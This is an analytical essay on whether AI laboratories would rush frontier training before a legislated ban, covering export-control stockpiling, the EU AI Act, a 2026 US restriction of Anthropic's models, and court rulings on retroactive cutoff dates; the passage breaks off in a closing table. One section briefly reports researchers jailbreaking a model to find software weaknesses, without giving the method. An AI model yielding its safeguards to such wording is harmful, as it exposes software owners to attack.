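The rush to buy trucks is a poor guide to the damage an AI rush would do. A company that buys a truck in 2006 doesn't need to buy one in 2007, so lower sales later offset some or all of the surge. A training ban would already stop later training above its threshold, so a rush couldn't reduce that training any further. The new engines also raised the cost of a truck by perhaps a tenth at most, while a ban would make new frontier models unavailable at any price. Laboratories would therefore have a much stronger reason to act early than freight companies did.

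The fishing study suggests a better measure of the damage: how long a ban must last to prevent as much activity as the rush added. On the earlier figures for OpenAI's late-2025 fleet, moving half of its research chips to final training runs for six months would add about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI would normally need two years to do that much final training at a constant rate, so the ban would have to last two years to offset the rush. If the fleet would otherwise have kept growing fourfold a year, the ban would offset the rush in less than ten months.

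This calculation treats every operation as equally important, which is reasonable for hours of fishing but misleading for AI. A truck carries one load at a time and eventually wears out, whereas a laboratory can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has and run it for years. A single dangerous model completed before the cutoff could therefore do most of the harm of ten. Cutting early truck purchases by 90% would be a great success, but cutting the number of extra frontier models from ten to one might achieve much less.

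The fishing and habitat cases are closer to AI because the loss outlasts the rush. If boats push a fish population below the level it needs to recover, the damage can last far longer than a year and a half, and a new housing estate will not turn back into owl habitat. Lawmakers could still remove an extra model trained in the rush by banning possession, but only if nobody had published the weights or stolen a copy. Exempt models would also become outdated more slowly under a training ban, because laboratories could not train better ones.

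HFCs are the best match for the exemption. Importers stocked up on gas that would stay legal to sell after new supply was restricted, much as laboratories might stock up on exempt models. Unlike a stock of gas, however, a model is not used up when a laboratory sells access to it.

The evidence on who acts early is more useful. Timber companies responded where small landowners did not, large trucking companies led the buying in 2006, and the fleets already in the Phoenix Islands did most of the extra fishing there. Frontier laboratories are similarly able to act early because they already own or rent the chips, employ the engineers and follow legislation closely. Today's leading laboratories would probably account for most of a training rush.

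Unlike a trucking company, a laboratory that rushed would also risk provoking a stricter law. Individual agreements are also practical because there are so few laboratories. These could resemble the safe harbor scheme, in which the government assures each owner that waiting will not leave them worse off.

Frontier training also needs equipment that is hard to hide. Satellite images show a gigawatt data center, and its electricity supplier knows roughly how much power it uses. But the data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, whereas satellites can tell when a boat is fishing by how it moves. Outsiders could see a laboratory expanding its sites but could easily miss it moving existing chips to training, which is how most of the extra training would happen with six months' notice or less.

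## How have AI and chip companies behaved before their own deadlines?

AI companies and their suppliers have also faced deadlines, though none was for a ban on training. The closest cases are export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain products abroad. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have used these controls to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Chinese companies can keep whatever arrives before a control takes effect, so they have the same reason to hurry as someone buying a gun before a ban.

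### Chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch government already kept ASML's most advanced type out of China. In March 2023 it announced that the best machines of the older "immersion" type would also need an export licence, and it published the rule on 30 June, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The rule took effect on 1 September, but TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reported that the government had licensed ASML to keep shipping until the end of the year and that the company expected almost no licences after that. Chinese chipmakers therefore had nearly ten months between the announcement and the practical deadline.

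ASML's deliveries to China rose steeply during those months. The shares below come from TrendForce and, for the last quarter, Counterpoint Research. Multiplying them by ASML's machine sales gives the approximate value of the deliveries.

| Quarter of 2023 | ASML's machine sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €5.3 billion | 8% | €0.4 billion |
| Second | €5.6 billion | 24% | €1.3 billion |
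| Third | €5.3 billion | 46% | €2.4 billion |
| Fourth | €5.7 billion | 39% | €2.2 billion |

China accounted for 29% of ASML's machine sales over the whole of 2023, up from 14% in 2022, according to Malay Mail (2024). ASML's total sales also grew, so its machine sales to China nearly tripled, from about €2.2 billion to €6.4 billion.

Bloomberg attributed the jump to stockpiling, reporting in the Taipei Times (2023) that Chinese chipmakers had "boosted orders ahead of looming export controls". ASML gave a different explanation on its October call with investors. Chinese customers had placed most of the year's orders in 2022, and for two years ASML had delivered less than half of what they asked for, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. ASML could ship the Chinese orders in 2023 because customers elsewhere postponed their purchases.

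ASML's order book supports the explanation, although the company had a motive to play down any stockpiling, since a rush of shipments before a deadline could have annoyed Washington. New orders from all customers fell by 42% in the third quarter, to €2.6 billion, according to South China Morning Post's *ASML chip-making equipment sales fall as China rushes to secure tools*. With a total that low, a large wave of new Chinese orders is unlikely.

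The Dutch rule also covered too few machines to explain the increase, most of which came from machines that Chinese companies could go on buying. ASML's chief executive said in October that the restrictions affected around 15% of its sales to China, as Sterling reported for Reuters. Its finance chief later put the figure at 10–15%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). Even at 15%, the restricted machines made up only about €1 billion of the 2023 sales to China, which rose by €4.2 billion.

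Chinese chipmakers may have worried that later rules would cover those machines too, and in October 2023 the United States did restrict some less advanced immersion machines for a limited number of Chinese factories. The 2022 orders don't rule out a rush either. News outlets revealed in July 2022 that the United States was pressing the Dutch government to restrict ASML, so some buyers may have been hurrying long before the official announcement.

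China still accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024, or about €1.9 billion. If buyers had only moved purchases forward, deliveries should have dropped that year, as truck sales did in 2007. Most likely, ASML was working through a backlog while China expanded its chip industry, with some stockpiling against export controls in general. The Dutch deadline alone probably explains little of the growth.

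Some customers who were counting on shipments in the last weeks of 2023 lost out because the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's shipping licence before it expired. The revocation affected a small number of Chinese buyers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). A company that waits until late in a notice period risks the government shortening it.

### Nvidia chips and memory

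Chinese orders for Nvidia's AI chips are better evidence of a rush, although many of the chips never arrived. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips to stay within the limits. By the summer of 2023, Chinese companies expected Washington to restrict those as well. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

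The new American rule came out on 17 October 2023 and was due to take effect on 17 November (Federal Register, 2023), which should have left a month for deliveries. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement already applied to its main AI chips, so the company could no longer ship the 2024 orders to China without a licence.

Something similar happened with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in early April 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. About a week later, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter before the restriction. It could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could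 no longer sell.

Fear of new controls was only one reason for the H20 orders. Companies across China also wanted chips to run a very popular model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released in January 2025. The $16 billion in orders is therefore an upper limit on the size of the rush. Deliveries mattered more, and they were much smaller.

Buyers had more time to stockpile memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling it since early that year because they expected American restrictions. China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2024. The United States announced the restrictions on 2 December and did not require compliance with some of them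 until the end of the month.

A 30% share doesn't show how much China would have bought anyway, since demand for this memory was rising everywhere. But Reuters' sources described the purchases as stockpiling, which is more direct evidence of motive than anything in the ASML case. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before the restrictions, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C AI chips, which use eight stacks each. If the estimate is roughly right, stockpiling one component let Huawei keep making AI chips long after the legal supply had stopped.

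A laboratory facing a training ban would have less use for a stockpile of parts, because it could not legally train a new frontier model on chips that arrived after the cutoff. It would need its chips early enough to finish a run before then. The Nvidia cases suggest that a government can remove the last weeks of a notice period by letter, and those weeks are probably the most valuable to a company rushing to beat the deadline.

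### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act set a deadline for the models themselves. Article 111 gave general-purpose models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply, until 2 August 2027. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately. The EU published the final text in July 2024, so laboratories had more than a year to bring releases forward.

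If they had done so, one would expect a cluster of major releases in late July 2025 and a lull in August.

| Date in 2025 | Release |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| 11 July | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) |
| 28 July | GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) |
| **2 August** | **Cutoff date** |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) and gpt-oss (OpenAI) |
| 7 August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
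| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) |

These releases did not cluster before the cutoff. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model in two years, five days too late for the exemption. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after the cutoff, although a court might treat it as a version of an older model. Google released Deep Think one day before the cutoff, but it was a slower, more careful mode of an existing model. A small effect could go unnoticed in a list this short, but the list rules out a general scramble to release models in July.

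The Act is a weak test because its exemption was worth little. Developers of new models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already agreed to follow a voluntary code that covered these duties. The European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties until August 2026, and most models released in July 2025 would be obsolete before their two extra years ran out.

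The scarcity rent R in the earlier formula was close to zero because rivals could keep releasing new models after the cutoff. The harm from launching a flagship a week early, with testing unfinished, might have outweighed the benefit of the paperwork avoided through the exemption. The absence of a rush therefore fits the economic reasoning, but it is very little evidence of what laboratories would do if the law stopped them from training new models at all.

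The Act is more generous to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption has no end date, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a stronger reason to release early than two extra years would, and it also discourages later improvements.

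The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both the rules and the cutoff for the exemption, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A company that had rushed out a product by July 2026 to qualify for the exemption would have gained nothing, because its competitors now had at least 16 more months to do the same.

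### Pauses on new data centers

In addition to the federal moratorium bill, American data center developers face deadlines from states, counties and towns that want to pause construction. Whether developers hurry depends partly on what exempts them. In New York, a developer generally needs a valid permit and substantial construction to be exempt from a new restriction. In Texas, local governments must generally judge a project by the rules in force when the developer first applied for a permit. A threatened pause would probably lead developers to start building early in New York and apply for permits early in Texas.

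Nobody appears to have published a count of filings that would test this for either New York's pause on permits or the Texas pause on grid approvals. Even a large rise in applications before a pause would be hard to interpret, because it would have to stand out against rapid existing growth. Requests to connect large users to the main Texas grid, for example, grew from about 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to more than 200 gigawatts by November 2025, over twice the grid's record demand. Most came from data centers, and many were speculative, because developers often apply in several places and build in one.

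Local opposition can also drive developers away before a pause begins. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centers after the developer of a large proposed site withdrew its application.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's newest models

The US government gave Anthropic almost no time to react when it restricted two of the company's models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of wording requests that got around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify weaknesses in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott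 Bessent about the jailbreak on 11 June.

At 1 p.m. the next day, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The company did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

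The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it now needs an export licence. Such a letter binds immediately, whereas the department would usually have to publish a draft of an ordinary regulation and invite comments (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had regularly used these letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Just Security). But this letter was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the letter had not needed a review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

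The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

The harder question is whether letting foreigners use a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay rejects this argument because the same rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner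 as an export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein, however, considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. No court had settled the matter before the government lifted the controls.

Anthropic had some warning that the government was taking a closer interest. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The government told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Herrera and Nolan, citing a Washington Post report, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the release, though there is no sign that Anthropic knew this.

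The order can't have caused extra training of Anthropic's Fable, because the model must have been nearly finished before the order appeared. Anthropic could still have brought the launch forward by a few days to release Fable before the review became a real obstacle, since it launched the model only seven days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company doubled the number of staff working on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, so it was preparing the release well before 2 June. TechSpot states that Anthropic launched the model without briefing the government first, but Axios' source said that the company had announced the date to officials several times and that they had not objected.

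Anthropic's customers had no chance to rush because they did not know the government was about to act. They also had little to stockpile, since users can't store access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. But a competitor with a few weeks' warning could have collected millions of the model's answers for distillation.

The government eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting approved organizations use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). According to DW, it lifted them entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. Fable was available again the next day.

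The episode changed what laboratories can expect for their next models. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models whose developers bypassed the voluntary review. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos' level would have to go through the administration. If a laboratory rushed to finish a powerful model before a training ban, officials could therefore stop most of its sales in an afternoon without a new law, which raises r, the chance of losing the exemption.

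The effect on r is limited, however, because the order restricted access rather than training or possession. Anthropic kept the weights, and the order did not stop its American employees from using the models. Under a training ban, a laboratory might gain more from using such a model for research than from selling it.

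## Which cutoff date should a ban use, and would courts accept a past one?

Officials could restrict Anthropic's models in an afternoon because they did not need a new law. A training ban probably would need one, and Congress debates bills in public for months or years. Congress can't stop laboratories from training models during the debate, but it can decide whether they may keep those models.

The cutoff date matters only if the law restricts finished models as well as training, because a ban on new training alone would not affect existing models, whenever they were made. So suppose a law bans training above some threshold and also bans keeping or using any model above it, except for models that existed by the cutoff date.

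### Five dates on one calendar

Suppose that on 1 January 2028 nobody outside the sponsors' offices knows about a planned ban. The sponsors announce it on 1 March and introduce the bill on 1 April. The president signs the bill on 1 October, and the ban takes effect on 1 April 2029. One laboratory finishes models in December 2027, February 2028, mid-March 2028, August 2028 and January 2029. It started the March model in January 2028, before it knew about the ban.

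| Cutoff date | Exempt models | Time to rush after the announcement | Most extra training (FLOP) | Who could fairly complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2029, when the ban takes effect | All five | 13 months | 4.7 × 10^27 | Rivals that held back |
| 1 October 2028, enactment | All except January 2029 | 7 months | 2.5 × 10^27 | Rivals that held back |
| 1 April 2028, introduction of the bill | December, February and March | 1 month | 3.6 × 10^26 | Developers who expected the bill to fail |
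| 1 March 2028, announcement | December and February | None | None | The developer of the March model |
| 1 January 2028, before any announcement | December only | None | None | The developer of the February model, who had no warning at all |

The fourth column uses the earlier estimate that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have added about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month to its final training runs by moving half of its research chips to them. OpenAI will have far more chips by 2028, so the differences between the rows matter more than the totals.

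An earlier cutoff also forces a laboratory to decide whether to rush when it is less sure that the ban will pass. If the law exempts every model that exists when the ban takes effect, the laboratory can wait until the president has signed and still have six months to train. The ban is nearly certain by then, so the laboratory gains close to $18 billion by rushing, using the earlier figures of a $20 billion scarcity rent and a $2 billion extra cost. If the cutoff is the date of enactment, the laboratory would have to start a three-month run in July. If the bill then had an even chance of passing, the expected gain would be $8 billion. If the cutoff is the date of introduction, the laboratory would have to act in March, when the bill might have a 5% chance, and it would lose $1 billion on average.

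Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving the cutoff back to the bill's introduction. Moving it back to the announcement removes one more month, but the sponsors could also remove that month by publishing the text on the day they announce the plan. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar left a 20-day gap between the two.

The only real use of a cutoff date before any announcement is to deal with leaks. If a congressional aide told a laboratory about the plan in January, the laboratory could finish an exempt model before its rivals knew anything. But a cutoff of 1 January would also apply to laboratories that had heard nothing. Unless there is evidence of a leak, the small extra benefit doesn't seem to justify that.

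An early cutoff can also discourage ordinary training, because a laboratory might lose a model it would have trained anyway. If the laboratory would lose $3 billion of a run's ordinary cost under the ban, a 5% chance of the bill passing means an expected loss of $150 million, which matters little. At an 80% chance, the expected loss is $2.4 billion, and some laboratories would cancel or shrink their runs. Supporters of the ban would welcome that, but if the bill then narrowly failed, the public would have gone without those models for no benefit.

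### Rules that count from the proposal

American air pollution law has used an early cutoff since 1970. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set emission standards for new power stations, factories and other fixed sources of pollution. The U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources* defines a source as "new" if its construction or modification begins after EPA publishes the proposed or final standard, whichever comes first. EPA has a year after publishing the proposal to issue the final rule, which takes effect immediately.

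A company that starts building during that year does nothing illegal, but it has to meet the final standard once the standard takes effect, because the Act forbids operating a new source that violates it. The company also has to build without knowing exactly what the final standard will require. An AI law could work the same way. Training during the debate would stay legal, but the laboratory would know that it could not keep or use the model once the ban began.

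Congress has not always used the proposal date as the cutoff, even within the same Act. In 1977 it began to require permits for large new sources of pollution in areas with clean air. The Environmental Law Reporter (1978) noted that this requirement covered facilities whose construction began "after the date of enactment". A developer tracking the bill could therefore avoid the requirement by starting construction before the president signed the bill.

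An agency can also change or withdraw a proposal. In April 2012 EPA proposed its first carbon dioxide limits for new power stations. It withdrew them and published a different proposal in January 2014, which moved the cutoff by 21 months, so any developer who had put off building because of the first proposal had delayed unnecessarily.

An early date also does not prevent arguments about who met it. The Potomac Electric Power Company claimed to have begun constructing a boiler before EPA published a standard on 17 August 1971. EPA disagreed, and the dispute was still before an appeals court in 1981 (opinion by Judge Phillips, 1981).

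The proposal date works better as a cutoff for an agency rule than it would for an act of Congress. An agency can adopt a rule it proposes, so companies have good reason to take the proposal seriously. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and only a few percent of bills become law.

Tax authorities often go further and apply a change from the day they announce it, because taxpayers can rearrange their affairs in hours. A Dutch law that came into force on 29 December 1995 limited the option to charge value added tax (VAT) on leased property. According to an opinion written for the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, the law applied from 6 p.m. on 31 March 1995, the day the finance ministry announced the plan in a press release. The ministry warned in the release that the law would reach back to that day, so anyone who signed a lease that evening to keep the tax advantage had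 fair warning.

### Employers who left before the law changed

The closest American precedent concerns pensions. In some industries, many employers pay into one shared pension plan. Under a 1974 law, an employer that left such a plan owed money only if the plan failed within five years and the federal Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures pensions, chose to cover the benefits. The most it could owe was 30% of its net worth. Many plans were short of money, and every departure left the remaining employers with a larger bill.

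On 27 February 1979, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) recommended charging every employer that left a pension plan a fixed share of the plan's shortfall. This gave employers a reason to leave before the law changed, so the first bills applied the charge to anyone who left after the date of the recommendation. PBGC's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that every bill and committee report from then on contained a retroactive date.

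The debate lasted much longer than the sponsors had hoped. A staff member called the date "a controversial issue" at the Senate Finance Committee's *Open executive session to consider S. 1076*, and in 1980 the Senate postponed the date by 14 months, to 29 April 1980. The president signed the law on 26 September, so the final version applied retroactively to about the previous five months.

R. A. Gray & Co., a building firm in Oregon, left its pension plan during those five months. In February 1980 it had told the carpenters' union that it would end their agreement when it expired on 1 June. The plan then billed the firm $201,359. Gray sued, arguing that Congress had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by charging it for a departure that came before the law. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Gray's argument in *Pension Benefit Guaranty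 Corporation v. R. A. Gray & Co.* (1984).

In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice William Brennan asked only whether Congress had a rational purpose in applying the law to earlier departures. He easily found one, which was to stop employers from "taking advantage of a lengthy legislative process" by leaving while Congress debated. He also noted that Congress had backdated the law only as far as it thought necessary, and that it often backdates economic laws by short periods.

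Gray had argued that due process required notice and a chance to adapt. Brennan doubted that a backdated law would be invalid even if Congress passed it suddenly and without debate. He wrote that employers had ample notice anyway, because every version of the bill contained a retroactive date.

A ban on AI training could rely on the same purpose almost word for word. To make the argument as strong as possible, the sponsors should put the cutoff in the bill's first version and keep it there. The Sanders–Casar bill apparently contains no such date, so a laboratory that trained a model in late 2026 could fairly say it had no warning of one.

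Congress then gave Gray the relief that the Supreme Court had denied it. On 18 July 1984, a month after the ruling, the president signed a tax law that cancelled the charge for every employer that had left a plan before 26 September 1980. Plans had to refund whatever those employers had paid, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2011). A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *IAM Nat. Pension Fund v. Allied Corp* (1984) that "the Supreme Court was not to have the last word." PBGC explained the change to pension plans in its *Multiemployer Bulletin* (1985).

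So employers who ignored any version of the retroactive date escaped the charge in the end, and a laboratory's lawyers would notice that. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance of a ban, rushing is still worthwhile if the laboratory thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that lawmakers will exempt its model after all.

But an AI company would gain less from a late reversal than Gray did. Gray's $201,359 refund still had value after four years, but a frontier model that nobody had been able to use for that long might be worth almost nothing. If the owner had deleted the weights to comply with the law, there would be no model to return.

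### How far back can Congress go?

Gray is generous to Congress, and three later Supreme Court cases help to show where the limits might lie.

Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a ban meant to cover models trained during the debate would need to state the date explicitly. Barbara Landgraf had been sexually harassed at work and lost her case. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that let victims claim damages, and she asked the courts to apply it to her. The Supreme Court refused, holding that courts should presume a new law does not attach new consequences to events that were over before its enactment, unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If a ban mentioned only "unlicensed models", a court might well read it as exempting everything trained before the law existed.

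In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change backdated to before it was announced, which supports setting a ban's cutoff before any announcement. A tax law of October 1986 included a deduction that accidentally let estates avoid large amounts of tax by buying a company's shares and selling them to its employees' ownership plan. Jerry Carlton, the executor of an estate, did this in December 1986 and cut the estate's tax by about $2.5 million. In January 1987 the tax authorities announced that they would limit the deduction. Congress changed the law in December 1987 and backdated the change to October 1986.

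Carlton had followed the law as written, and no one had announced a change when he acted. The Supreme Court still upheld the retroactive change, because Congress had a legitimate reason to correct its mistake and applied the correction back only slightly more than a year. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but thought that a law reaching back beyond the year before the legislative session in which it passed would raise serious constitutional questions.

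O'Connor had also been cautious about the pension law. In a 1986 concurrence, which the O'Connor Institute has published, she pointed out that the Court had never decided whether the charge might in some circumstances be "so arbitrary and irrational" as to violate due process.

In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had gone too far. A 1992 law had ordered Eastern to pay for the health care of miners who had worked for it before 1965, when it moved its coal mining into a subsidiary, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five of the nine justices found this unconstitutional, but they did not agree on why. Four of them stressed that the burden was severe and out of proportion to anything Eastern had done, and that the company could not have foreseen it.

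A cutoff at the date an AI ban is announced would be much closer to Gray than to Eastern, because the laboratory would know about the rule before it finished the model and could avoid the loss by not training. Lower courts would have to follow Gray, but none of the justices who decided it are still on the Supreme Court, and their successors might be less deferential.

### Punishing past training

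The Constitution is stricter about criminal law. Article I forbids ex post facto laws, which punish people for something that was legal when they did it or increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. A ban enacted in October 2028 could not send an engineer to prison for a training run that ended that August. This matters because the Sanders–Casar bill includes long prison terms.

Gray also made this argument, but the trial court rejected it, and the company did not pursue it before the Supreme Court. Since 1798 the Court has applied the clause only to criminal punishment. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in the Eastern case that he would be willing to reconsider that limit, but no other justice joined him. A fine that Congress called "civil" might still count as punishment if it was severe enough.

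The clause does not protect what someone does after a law takes effect. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man in Georgia had legally bought alcohol before the state made possessing it a crime. The Supreme Court held that the state could seize the alcohol, because the law punished him for keeping it after the ban, not for having bought it. Similarly, Congress could make it a crime to keep a model after 1 April 2029, even if training it had been legal the previous August.

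American appeals courts have upheld a 1996 law that bars people convicted of domestic violence from having guns, even if they were convicted before it passed. The courts reasoned that the crime is having the gun after the law took effect. A lawyer for the laboratory might object that the AI offence still depends on a past event, since the law would treat two identical models differently according to when their developers trained them, but the gun law makes a similar distinction between people.

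A run still in progress when the ban took effect would get no protection either, since each further day of training would be a new act. But the owner of a finished model needs enough time to comply. If the possession ban started at signature, a laboratory would be breaking the law before its engineers could delete the last copy. The six months between enactment and effect in the invented calendar would provide that time without giving anyone a reason to train, because of the early cutoff.

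### The German ship contracts

In the 1990s, Germany let investors in merchant ships deduct up to 40% of a ship's cost from their taxable income within about five years. On 25 April 1996 the government announced that it would end the tax break for ships ordered after 30 April, which gave buyers five days. The announcement set off a rush of orders, and parliament changed the date in response.

After the announcement, buyers signed further contracts that could have cost the state tax revenue for years, according to the court's decision in Haufe's *Rückwirkende Abschaffung steuerlicher Begünstigung von Schiffbauverträgen* ("Retroactive abolition of tax relief for shipbuilding contracts"). A committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, first considered moving the cutoff back to 1 January, then settled on the day of the announcement, as the finance minister had suggested. The Bundestag passed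 the law on 7 November.

On 30 April, the last day the government had allowed, one company had signed a contract with a shipyard in Taiwan for a ship costing about $32 million. Without the tax break the company could hardly find investors, and it said it might go bankrupt. It complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that it had trusted the government's date.

The court ruled against the company in December 1997 (BVerfGE 97, 67). People may normally rely on the existing law until the Bundestag votes to change it, here until 7 November. But the court accepted an exception for compelling reasons of public interest. It reasoned that making laws properly takes time, and parliament must be able to stop people from using that time to defeat the law. The government's announcement did not entitle the company to the extra five days, since only parliament could decide the date. Knowing that a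 change was coming, the company should have postponed the contract, insisted on a right to withdraw, or accepted the risk.

One judge disagreed because, in his view, the government had confirmed that the old law would apply until 30 April, and a state should stand by what its leaders say. He pointed out that ending the tax break would bring in only 75 million marks a year, too little to justify breaking that trust. He also noted that a backdated cutoff could not influence contracts that buyers had already signed.

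The last point is right about those buyers, but the decision affects people who face the next announcement. After 1997, a German company that hears of a grace period can no longer be sure of getting one. The dissent makes a good case for a different precaution. A government that wants an announcement-date cutoff should announce that date from the start and not invite people to act by a later one.

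German law would probably treat an AI cutoff more leniently than it treated the ship contracts. Earlier rulings, such as the Federal Constitutional Court's *German-Swiss Double Taxation Agreement* (1986), distinguish two kinds of retroactive law. A law with "true" retroactivity changes the legal consequences for a period that is already over, and is generally forbidden. A law with "unreal" retroactivity has only future consequences but applies to things people began in the past, and courts allow it more readily. In the ship decision, the court did not settle which kind the law was, because the law passed even the stricter test. A ban on keeping a model looks like the second kind if it applies only from next April onwards, however early the cutoff date.

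A court could still reject some dates. The tax scholar Hey (2002) saw the ship decision as part of the court's shift from looking to the end of the tax year towards protecting people from the moment they act. On that view, the laboratory that started its March model in January would have a better claim than one that started after the announcement. The Federal Constitutional Court also found a tax change partly unconstitutional although its retroactivity was only "unreal" (BVerfG, 2010). It later refused to let parliament backdate a tax rule on investment funds by describing it as a clarification (Federal Constitutional Court, 2013).

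### The test in EU law

If the EU itself banned frontier training, the starting point would be the Court of Justice's *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979). During a currency crisis in early 1973, the European Commission extended border charges to imported wine. It published the regulation on 12 March but applied it from 26 February. Racke, a German wine importer that had taken Yugoslav wine out of its warehouse in March, wanted the charges refunded.

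The court held that EU measures should not normally apply from a date before their publication. It allowed an exception if two conditions are met:

1. The purpose of the measure requires the earlier date.
2. The measure respects the legitimate expectations of the people it affects.

The court accepted the charges because they could offset a currency change only if they applied from about the time it happened, and because wine traders knew that such a change might bring new charges. The Commission had also taken steps to alert the traders.

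The Court of Justice later heard a case on the Dutch VAT law that was much closer to a pre-ban rush. In *Stichting "Goed Wonen" v Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2005), it ruled that a country may, in exceptional cases, backdate a tax law to prevent large-scale use of artificial tax arrangements while parliament debates the law. People must have been warned of the law and its retroactive effect clearly enough to understand the consequences, but a press release could be enough.

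The ship orders in Germany were for real ships, which weakens any argument by a laboratory that training a model is a normal business activity and not an artificial arrangement. The early date also has the same purpose in both cases, which is to stop the people affected from defeating the law before it exists. An AI cutoff at the announcement would have a good chance under the EU test if the announcement named the date and described which models the law would cover.

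The court has been less tolerant of cutoffs that penalize people for cooperating. In the late 1970s the European Community paid farmers to stop selling milk for several years. It later introduced milk quotas based on recent production, and some of those farmers got no quota because they had produced nothing. In a case that Lexploria summarizes, the court decided that the Community could use a cutoff date, but not one that shut out farmers for keeping their promise. A laboratory that had no finished model on the cutoff date because it had paused a training run at a government's request could make the same complaint.

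European law also forbids retroactive criminal punishment, under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. As in the United States, the safest course is to leave past training unpunished and regulate what happens to the model afterwards.

### When the debate drags on

The next table lists how far each law reached back before its publication or enactment.

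| Case | Reached back | Warning before people acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racke (EU, wine charges) | 2 weeks | Commission alerted the trade | Upheld |
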